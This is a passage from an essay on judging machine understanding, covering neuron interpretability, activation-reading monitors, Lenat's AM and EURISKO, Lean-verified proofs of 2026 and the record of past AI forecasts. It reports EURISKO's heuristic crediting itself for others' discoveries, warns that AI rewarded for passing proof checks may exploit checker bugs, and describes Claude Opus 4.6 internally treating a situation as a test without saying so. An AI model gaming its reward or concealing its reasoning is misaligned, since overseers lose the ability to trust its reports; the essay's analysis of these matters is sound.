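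That view is now in dispute. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that about 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if their positive and negative activations are counted separately. Some neurons that appeared to mix jobs had related uses. One began by detecting "iy", then came to respond to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", even though that phrase doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on where one draws the line between one job and two, and presents the thesis as a working hypothesis.

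Checking a neuron's effect on the output can also correct its label. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that promotes the word "John" both for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel and for one about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. An automated description based on the texts that activated the neuron did not mention John, and someone reading those texts could easily have concluded that the neuron mixed religion with hacking. In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

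The best protection against wishful descriptions of a neuron is to test what they predict. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave a second model only the written description of a neuron and asked whether the neuron would respond to a passage. The model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That test is fairly easy, since random text seldom relates to the neuron's subject and a vague description might do nearly as well. In a harder test, they switched the neuron off and put back values guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired, which merely wishful descriptions would not have done.

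If neurons are good units, researchers can study a network directly and avoid the errors that a sparse autoencoder adds. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations in terms of neurons need be no longer than explanations in terms of learned features, but they may still be too long to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token to predict almost as well as they did with all of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. A person who understood every neuron separately might still be unable to follow how so many of them combine.

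### From full explanations to monitors

Because whole networks are hard to explain, the largest research groups have changed their goals. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed to understand networks completely, but it now gives priority to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which does this much better than earlier Claude models, so its text reveals less about how it got an answer.

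Some of the new tools translate activations into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a set of activations in words and another copy to rebuild the activations from the description. Both copies are rewarded according to how accurate the reconstruction is. When the tool was used on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model had represented a situation as a test, though its replies did not mention this.

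These descriptions are themselves fluent output from a language model, and nothing in the training explicitly rewards accuracy. If a description contains one true phrase and one false one, and the second copy rebuilds the activations from the true phrase alone, training does not penalize the false phrase, and a reader cannot tell which is which. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies by other methods, including changing the prompts. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for its products, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

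## Discoveries and proofs that can be checked

A network's activations are hard to interpret, but a mathematician can check, line by line, a proof the network wrote without interpreting them. The result does not depend on who or what wrote the proof, or on how impressive the program seems. The check establishes only whether the proof is correct, and people often ask broader questions, as the reception of AM, a 1976 program, shows.

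### AM and the rediscovery of arithmetic

Douglas Lenat, who later started Cyc, wrote AM for his doctorate at Stanford. It began with 115 concepts, mostly about sets, and roughly 250 heuristics, which are rules of thumb for inventing concepts and judging how interesting they are. AM kept a list of possible tasks, each with reasons for doing it, and worked on the one with the highest rating. One task was to generalise prime numbers because the concept had proved useful.

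Each concept had a definition, a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it. The definition of a set of sets checked that a thing was a set and that all its members were sets. AM replaced "set" with "list" to get a test for lists of lists, and could then look for examples and patterns. It arrived at numbers in a similar way. Its test for equality compared the first members of two collections, then the next two, and so on. Few pairs of collections passed, so AM loosened the test by dropping the comparison of members. The new test checked only that both collections ran out at the same time, which means they have the same number of members.

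In *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977), Lenat reported that AM had rediscovered hundreds of concepts in an hour, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. He also listed theorems, such as the rule that a whole number can be broken into primes in only one way. AM could not prove theorems, but it found patterns in its examples and proposed them as conjectures. It also produced useless concepts, such as an operation that tested whether two things were equal and put the answer, "true" or "false", into a set.

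AM caused a stir. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that it "seemed to bring the dream of super-intelligent machines to our doorstep". Arithmetic is plainly worth discovering, so critics focused on how much of the work AM had done. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, compared Lenat's general description of the program with the detailed rules in his thesis and found that they did not match. Lenat admitted some sloppiness. The thesis presented more than 240 separate rules, but the code had about 150, some of them very large. He maintained that he had described the overall procedure correctly. But a reader could not tell whether a famous concept had come from a general heuristic or mostly from one large piece of code.

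Lenat's own explanation did more to weaken the claims made for AM. In *EURISKO* (1983), he argued that AM had succeeded because Lisp closely matches mathematics. A small change to a short Lisp definition of a mathematical concept often produces another mathematical concept, so AM could find good ones while knowing little about them. Once the definitions had grown from a couple of lines to half a page, such changes seldom produced anything useful. Given this explanation, Lenat wrote, "it appears much more like a fluke that AM worked". He also attached little significance to its discovery of arithmetic, because he had supplied a kind of collection that is the natural way to represent numbers. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown acknowledged that the program raised questions about "where the meaning really resides".

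The computer scientist Tom Dietterich considered AM a success in its behaviour but "a methodological failure", because nobody had run follow-up experiments to find out why it worked and why it stopped. One obvious experiment would have been to define the same concepts in a different notation and see whether AM still found numbers.

### EURISKO's fleets

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could also invent heuristics. In 1981 he entered it in a national tournament of Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships under rules that filled several books. Battle results are a more objective test than ratings of how interesting a concept is. EURISKO simulated battles between its own fleets, looked for differences between winners and losers, and turned these into rules for the next design.

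Lenat had given EURISKO a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. After 1,300 hours of computing, it had 96 slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons. Most rivals brought about 20 large ships. In a typical first exchange of fire, EURISKO lost 15 ships and sank 5, leaving it with 81 ships against the rival's 15. A few rounds later, the rival had none. EURISKO won the tournament and became the top-ranked player in the United States, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*. It won again in 1982, although the organisers had changed the rules.

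EURISKO's victories were real, but they showed a grasp of the game's rules rather than of naval warfare. Under the rules, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit removed one person and left enough crew to run the ship. Lenat called such finds loopholes and thought the program's lack of common sense had helped. Human players designed fleets by analogy with real ones and never considered the odd designs that gave EURISKO its advantages.

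The victories also don't show how much of the work EURISKO did. Each morning Lenat went through the night's results, deleted heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded the ones he liked. He credited himself with about 60% of the win and the program with 40%, and said neither could have won alone. Nobody ran EURISKO without him to test that estimate.

A program can also learn to satisfy the check instead of doing the work. One of EURISKO's new heuristics quickly earned a worth of 999, close to the maximum. Lenat eventually found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. He had to move part of the code out of the program's reach.

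### Erdős problems that were already solved

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of mathematical problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists which are still open. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers by other people that already solved the problems, and Bloom's site had listed them as open only because he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

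The solutions were correct, so checking the mathematics would not have exposed the false claim, which was about who had found them. A few days earlier Sébastien Bubeck, also of OpenAI, had accurately described a similar case, in which GPT-5 found that a problem listed as open had been solved twenty years before. Finding such a paper is difficult, because its author may use different terms or mention the result only in passing. Some of the people who then mocked the false claim overlooked this difficulty and dismissed a useful search as if the model had done nothing.

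### What a proof checker verifies

For most of history, people could be sure of a new proof only after specialists had read it, and a specialist can miss a plausible mistake. A proof checker is a program that tests every step against the rules of logic. The one mathematicians use most is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, starts with a theorem that 2 equals 2. In Lean, a complete version looks like this:

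```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  rfl
```

The part between the colon and `:=` is the statement, and the part after `:=` is the proof. Here `rfl` stands for the principle that everything equals itself. An author who has not finished a proof can write `sorry` in its place. Lean then accepts the line provisionally and records the gap. Longer proofs use previously checked theorems, many of them from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000.

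Formal proofs used to be slow to write. Hales (2026) says in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and ran to 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's system produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

Lean checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the formal statement means what the author says it means in English. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> ≠ *c*<sup>*n*</sup>. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and Lean would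 reject any proof of it. But a mistake in the formal statement can also turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and Lean would then accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

An expert can spot the zero in a moment, but other statements rest on long definitions. To state the classification of finite simple groups, a system built by the company Axiom used about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, many of them written by AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) agree that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems", but they warn that formalising everything in a hurry would probably do lasting damage.

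The checker can also have bugs. Lean had one that could have let it accept an invalid proof, and an AI system rewarded for passing the check may learn to exploit such bugs, much as one of EURISKO's heuristics gained credit by adding its name to the list of discoverers. Mathematicians therefore run important proofs through several independently written checkers.

### The results of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The papers contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 of these problems, about 9%, so the collection does not show how the model does on a typical one. This kind of selection would make a published conversation much weaker evidence, but it does not affect whether a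 proof is valid.

About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the others because of a sign error, which is easy to miss in a fluent paper but which Lean would have caught. But the code did not always cover a paper's main claim. Buzzard counted about 38 cases among 290 in which it did not even state the main theorem. One paper claimed to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proved only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper "came with Lean code" might easily have assumed that it did.

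Later in October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of setting *n* variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts. Researchers had found faster methods, but the exponent was still a fixed fraction of *n*, and the hypothesis was that it always would be. The new algorithm has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. This claim covers all sizes, so it had to be proved and could not be established by running the algorithm on examples. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the proof came with a machine-checked version in Lean and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic posted its own refutation and said that an internal Claude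 model had found the core algorithm without human input.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the function

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + … ,

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers for which the sum itself has no finite value. Apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, the hypothesis states, every *s* at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly ½. If so, the number of primes below any given point stays very close to a known estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. As Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, explains, he did not publish a conventional paper. He released 17 million lines of Lean.

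A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof. Specialists had already added the statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib and vetted it, so Alpöge could not have worded it to suit his proof. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched that statement exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Several checkers then accepted the proof, including two whose developers have formally proved that they cannot accept a false one. The communities ran these checks on an exported copy that could not execute any code hidden in the original files. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms and that one independent checker verified the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

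These results required more than fluency. A text that only resembled a proof would have failed at its first invalid step, however well it read. In the formula for a passed test, *s* is close to zero for these results, because a system that cannot produce a valid proof has almost no chance of getting an invalid one past several checkers. The models also could not have copied the answers, as happened with the Erdős problems in 2025, because nobody had published a solution.

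### Proof and understanding

People still disagree about whether a system that produces such proofs understands them. In principle, a program with no understanding could find any proof by generating every possible text and running the checker on each, but this would take far too long. If each step offered only ten choices, a proof of 100 steps would be one of 10<sup>100</sup> candidates. A system that finds a long proof must therefore be good at choosing steps that lead to one. Under the working definition of understanding, that counts as drawing the right consequences in new cases. Searle would answer that he could follow the same program without understanding any mathematics.

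A narrower doubt concerns the proof as a whole. Someone who understands a proof can usually say which idea makes it work, adapt it to a related problem and explain why it would fail if one condition changed. Lean tests none of these abilities. When KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) appeared, two days after Alpöge's announcement, no mathematician had yet understood the Riemann proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities said they looked forward to work that would explain its new ideas.

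Mathematicians had a similar complaint in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check nearly two thousand cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem. Many accepted that the theorem was true but felt they had not learned why. People had devised that method and the computer only carried it out, whereas the models of 2026 also contributed ideas. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says that he steered the work, first to an easier version of the problem and then to one where he hoped to combine two ideas, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. This is better evidence than the length of the code that Claude understood some of the mathematics, but it depends on Alpöge's account, as EURISKO's 40% depended on Lenat's. The checkers verified the proof without regard to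 who had contributed what.

It is also unclear how far the ability extends to work that no program can check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who expects the methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". One good reason to expect this is that developers can have a model attempt a testable task millions of times and reward every success automatically. They have no such test for whether a research report has identified the most important finding, and Epoch's graders found that the leading models were still weak at identifying it in November 2026.

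OpenAI's release provides some evidence on the other side. More than half of the papers, about 400, had no Lean code, and the company withdrew only three of these in the first weeks. The model could evidently write correct proofs in ordinary mathematical prose that no program had checked line by line. But specialists need a long time to read 400 papers, so more than three may have serious errors. Mathematical prose is also unusually close to something a computer can check. To find out how far the ability carries over, researchers would have to test the same models on work such as judging a historical argument, and have experts assess the answers without knowing who wrote them.

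### Authors who do not understand their papers

A correct proof used to be good evidence that the person who submitted it understood it, because there was hardly any other way to get one. This is no longer true, and STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027 in response. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, its programme committee writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years.

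The committee allows both authors and reviewers to use AI. It limits each author to five submissions and publishes them with the authors' names, which puts their reputations at stake. It also requires a video in which an author explains the work. The video is a weaker safeguard, since an author could read out an explanation that a model wrote, and viewers cannot interrupt to ask what would happen if one assumption were dropped.

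A group of theory faculty proposed something closer to Turing's oral examination. As Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (2026), they urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. A committee that does this in person can ask follow-up questions the candidate has not prepared for.

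## The record of predictions by enthusiasts and sceptics

Forecasts about AI can take decades to test, but many of the early ones can now be checked. If people had only ever expected too much of machines, nearly all the failed forecasts would have come from enthusiasts. A failed forecast is only indirect evidence that the forecaster credited a program with too much or too little understanding, because someone can judge today's program correctly and still guess wrongly about the next one. It helps to know the forecaster's reasons.

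### Russian into English

On 7 January 1954 reporters at IBM's headquarters in New York watched a computer translate Russian. An operator who did not know the language typed a sentence, and the machine printed "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." Léon Dostert of Georgetown University, who ran the project with IBM, said that in "five, perhaps three, years" machines might be translating several languages in important fields.

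The Georgetown-IBM program had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 stems and endings. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, traces how it translated a sentence about angles. The stem *ugl-* could mean "coal" or "angle", and a code stored with it made the program check a second code on the next item, the ending *-a*. That code matched the second meaning, so the program chose "angle". Another rule translated the ending as "of" and moved it to the front, giving "of angle".

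Most of the 60 or so sentences in the demonstration were about chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They obtain iron out of ore". None was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause. About 20 sentences on other subjects, including the one about thoughts, relied on dictionary entries written for the occasion, and reporters preferred these. Hutchins does not consider the demonstration a fraud, since the program ran as described and could have translated more chemistry sentences of the same kind. But the good English led observers to think that the program needed only a larger dictionary. When Georgetown received money for a full-scale project in 1956, its researchers studied the demonstration's method for a few months and abandoned it.

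In 1964 the American agencies funding machine translation appointed a committee, ALPAC, to assess the results. ALPAC (1966) reported that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". In one test, readers of unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. A system based on Georgetown's later work had mistranslated "guinea pigs" as "the maritime piglets". The committee printed some of the 1954 sentences for comparison and called such early results "deceptively encouraging".

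Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that it was unfair to compare systems working on unprepared text with a demonstration built around its own sentences. The committee's forecast was correct, though. The committee also did not rule out eventual success, and quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible but could not say when. According to Hutchins, the public and many scientists nevertheless concluded that machine translation had failed for good.

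### Ten years and twenty years

In November 1957 Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers that there were "now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". The published talk, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. It also predicted that in the same period most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

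Simon and Allen Newell had some evidence. They and a colleague had written a program that found proofs in logic. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes long extracts in which they cite other programs that played draughts and composed counterpoint. They admitted that successful examples were "still very few".

The chess prediction came true in 1997, after 40 years instead of ten. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, and the proofs of 2026 leave no doubt about the second prediction. The other two are hard to judge because the verdict depends so much on which critics and theories one counts. In a 1998 email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology"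 and said he would make them again. That overlooks the missed dates, but he was right about what computers could eventually do, which many people disputed when he made the predictions.

Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". It is usually cited from a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many old forecasts to their sources, dates it to 1960. Muehlhauser adds that Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs that involved rough surroundings or dealing with others face to face, so he was not predicting the end of human work. His claim about machines' capabilities was still wrong by a wide margin.

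Others in the field were less optimistic than Simon. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI. Only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42%, the largest group, thought it would take more than 50.

### Lighthill and the replies

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, a mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's view of AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. In the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), he supported work on automation and on computer models of the nervous system. He saw much less reason to fund the research meant to connect the two, which he called "Building Robots" and which included much of the basic work on robotics and language. He also found progress in machine translation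 very disappointing. The British academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

The council printed several replies with the survey. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland described what AI had contributed to psychology. Christopher Longuet-Higgins argued that AI's main value was as a science of the mind, which he called by a new name, "cognitive science". Donald Michie defended the robotics research at Edinburgh. Roger Needham, a computer scientist, disliked the label "artificial intelligence" but thought that condemning all the work under it would be as wrong as giving that work special access to money.

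In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy complained that Lighthill had left out the field's main subject, which was how any problem-solver, human or machine, can represent and use information. He conceded that the inventors of some general methods had published predictions that turned out wrong. He also accused his colleagues of the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which somebody gets a computer to do something new and writes a paper announcing it without explaining how the program works.

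In 1968 McCarthy bet the chess master David Levy £250 that a program would beat him within ten years. Michie joined McCarthy in the bet, and Levy won it in 1978. McCarthy also thought that master-level play would probably require programs to recognise patterns and "chess ideas", not just search more moves. But in 1983 a program called Belle reached master level mainly by searching faster on special hardware.

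### The Fifth Generation

In 1981 the Japanese government announced a ten-year plan to build a new kind of computer, the "fifth generation", which would reason with large stores of knowledge. The plan included a translation system that would have a vocabulary of 100,000 words and be 90% accurate, with people correcting the rest. Users would be able to speak to the machines and ask questions in ordinary language.

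When the main project ended in 1992, it had produced fast parallel computers for programs written as logical rules, but not the planned translator. Free translation services now exceed the target vocabulary and, for common languages, usually the target accuracy. These services use neural networks trained on text, which were not part of the plan. The planners were right that a computer could do the job, but wrong about the schedule and the kind of program it would take.

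### Why strong claims paid

Hutchins thinks Dostert's main aim in the 1954 demonstration was probably to attract research funding. The demonstration did so indirectly. Georgetown received no official support until 1956, after Soviet researchers had read about the experiment and started on a similar system. The grant came from the CIA through the National Science Foundation. Other translation groups, which had nothing of their own to demonstrate, disapproved of publicising research through newspapers.

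Oettinger (1963), a Harvard researcher who had given up on the idea, blamed "over-zealous propagandists" on both sides of the Iron Curtain and the wishful thinking of potential users. The *New York Times* reported "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the demonstrated device could store (reprinted in Hutchins 1994), which may have been true, but storing words was not the hard part.

Competition between countries had a similar effect in the 1980s. Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book presented the Japanese project as a challenge that America had to meet. American companies formed a research consortium, and Britain restored much of the funding it had cut after Lighthill's survey. In a 1982 article that Muehlhauser quotes, Patrick Winston, who ran the AI laboratory at MIT, recalled that when money was scarce, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". One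 colleague recalled, in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, that Simon defended bold predictions because they galvanised the field.

The press also exaggerated some claims. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. His denial is believable because the article has other errors, such as describing a robot called Shakey doing things it could not do and calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". But Minsky had written in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved "within a generation", so the magazine had exaggerated optimism that he did hold.

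The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the term "artificial intelligence" works as a brand. Researchers who had avoided it for years returned to it once neural networks succeeded. Films and novels had taught the public what an artificial intelligence was supposed to be like, and "machine learning" had no such associations.

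### The box in the pen

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the first full-time researcher in machine translation, became its best-known critic. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he describes a boy who looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Readers know that "pen" means a playpen here because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel declared that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work this out.

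Neighbouring words would not help, because a program that learned to choose the writing pen whenever "inkstand" occurs nearby would get "The pen was in the inkstand" right but misread "The inkstand was in the pen". Colleagues suggested giving the machine the facts it needed, and Bar-Hillel replied that it would then need a universal encyclopedia. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them. Bar-Hillel granted that a machine might do the same, but he knew of no serious proposal for making it do so in the situations where a person would.

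Bar-Hillel also warned against what others had called the "80% fallacy". Suppose a Russian sentence of 20 words has tens of thousands of possible translations, and a program settles all but four of the words. If each of those four has three possible meanings, 81 (3<sup>4</sup>) translations remain. Bar-Hillel expected the remaining cases to take many times the effort already spent, even though the work looks nearly finished.

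Bar-Hillel advised combining machines with human editors instead of waiting for full automation, which was good advice for decades. But Bar-Hillel (1962) also wrote that fully automatic translation "will never approach" the quality of a qualified human translator. Current language models do approach it, at least in widely used languages. They also translate the passage about the toy box correctly, using the French word for a playpen, and can explain why. His example no longer proves much, because it is famous and models were probably trained on discussions of it. The Winograd sentences, which models have largely solved, are better evidence, because several of them also depend on relative size.

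Bar-Hillel was right that this kind of translation requires knowledge of the world. But he wrongly assumed that somebody would have to write an encyclopedia of that knowledge by hand, and he treated the lack of any other proposal as proof that none was possible. In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), Minsky distinguishes between something being impossible and a person finding it hard to imagine. He also writes that most of the public thought AI was much more advanced than it was, while many computer experts wrongly thought machines would never really think.

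### Dreyfus and Hofstadter on chess

In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus wrote a critique called *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He compared Simon's chess prediction with existing programs and reported that a ten-year-old beginner had beaten one of them. In 1967 Dreyfus lost to Mac Hack, a new program from MIT. A newsletter for AI researchers announced the result under a headline that contrasted his loss with the child's win.

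Dreyfus answered that he had described the programs of 1965 and had never predicted that a computer could not beat him. He was right about what he had written, and one defeat of a weak amateur is little evidence against his argument. He had argued that programs that could only count out moves, unlike good players, would have too many possibilities to consider. Muehlhauser finds his criticism of 1960s methods largely correct and impressive in hindsight. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with those methods. He titled his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do* and its 1992 edition *What Computers Still Can't Do*.

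In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might refuse a game because it preferred to talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could not hold a conversation, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining up to 200 million positions a second.

In June 2022 Hofstadter published questions that he and his colleague David Bender had put to GPT-3. When they asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. When they asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been carried across Egypt for the second time, it gave a date. Hofstadter called the model "clueless about how clueless it is". By the working definition, failing to notice that a question is nonsense counts against understanding.

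Hofstadter's questions were weaker evidence than they seemed. In 2020 Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, had told GPT-3 to answer nonsensical questions with "yo be real", and it often distinguished them from sensible ones. The apparent lack of ability was partly due to a prompt that implied an ordinary answer was expected. Current models point out the false premises in Hofstadter's questions without that instruction.

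Hofstadter publicly changed his mind in a 2023 interview, saying that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he had expected machines like these to be centuries away. He still did not admire them, and that summer he published an article about an essay GPT-4 had written in his voice, which he found nothing like his own writing.

### One error or two

| Made | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
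| 1954 | Dostert: useful translation in three to five years | Decades late |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell: a computer chess champion within ten years | It took 40 |
| 1960 | Simon: machines able to do any human work within 20 years | Wrong |
| 1962 | Bar-Hillel: automatic translation will never approach good human work | Wrong |
| 1966 | ALPAC: no general machine translation in immediate prospect | Right |
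| 1968 | Levy: no program will beat him at chess within ten years | Right |
| 1979 | Hofstadter: only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess | Wrong |
| 1981 | Japanese planners: 90% accurate translation in about ten years | Late, and by another method |

The enthusiasts in this table were mostly wrong about how soon things would happen, while the sceptics whose predictions failed were wrong about what machines could do. Sceptics who predicted only the next few years did well. This record counts against the idea that the field has kept repeating one mistake, although enthusiasts and sceptics sometimes went wrong for the same reason. Feigenbaum and McCorduck recalled that many early researchers believed that understanding great chess playing would reveal the core of human thought. These enthusiasts concluded that progress in chess would bring general intelligence. Hofstadter,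 who believed something similar, concluded that mastering chess would require general intelligence first. Deep Blue showed that both had overestimated how much intelligence chess requires.

### The AI effect

After Deep Blue's victory, many people decided that chess had never required intelligence. Researchers call this habit the AI effect, and Haigh quotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler's version, "intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". If people apply that rule consistently, no machine can ever count as intelligent.

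The usual reply is that a solved test may have been a bad one. Haigh points out that researchers mastered chess with techniques that had little relevance to other tasks. On this view, people who stopped counting chess as a sign of intelligence had learned something about chess, much as Pfungst's readers had about tapping horses. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, observes that the milestones for general AI have regularly shifted, from beating the chess champion to writing text, and counts this against those who keep announcing its arrival rather than against sceptics.

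Either side can be right about a particular test, and the formula for a passed test offers a way to decide which. Someone who demotes a test should be able to name the shortcut that makes *s* high and propose a version of the test on which that shortcut would fail. Chess meets that standard because its shortcut, searching millions of positions, doesn't help with planning a holiday. A critic who rejects each new test without naming a shortcut has stopped using tests as evidence. Stating beforehand what a pass would show also helps. Hofstadter did this in print, so both he and his readers could see that he was wrong.

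### Underclaiming

In 2022 the language researcher Samuel Bowman warned his colleagues about underclaiming, his term for describing language systems as less capable than they are. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, he noted that papers often cited failures of old or weak models as if they applied to the technology in general. One of his main examples was Jia and Liang's experiment with misleading sentences, whose results researchers still cited years later, although newer models were much harder to mislead with them.

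Bowman thought such mistakes were easy to overlook because everyone was on guard against hype and modest claims sound responsible. But a researcher who denies that models can do something any user can see them doing will lose credibility, perhaps just when there is a real danger to warn about.

Haigh's article describes a good test, in which he gave ChatGPT six altered versions of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about whether a game-show contestant should switch doors. In one, the host opens a door and reveals the car, and ChatGPT still advised switching to a different door. This is strong evidence that its answer came from the familiar puzzle and not from the text it was given. But Haigh also wrote that building text one word at a time works against producing "new ideas and insights". That is a claim about the method and not just about ChatGPT, and it is an example of underclaiming, because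 language models also produce the proofs of 2026 one token at a time.

### Which predictions people remember

Famous predictions are a poor sample of what people expected. Muehlhauser examined a collection of 65 dated forecasts of human-level AI and found that about 70% came from three groups. Two of those groups had close ties to the people who assembled the collection. Most early AI papers gave no timetable. He suspects that researchers who doubted rapid progress had less reason to write about the subject than Simon or Minsky did.

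Inaccurate retellings further distort the sample of predictions. Haigh writes that Simon in 1960 predicted general-purpose superhuman intelligence "within a decade". Simon gave machines twenty years, claimed only that they would match human work, and described the jobs people would keep. Since his forecast failed anyway, few readers will check the wording.

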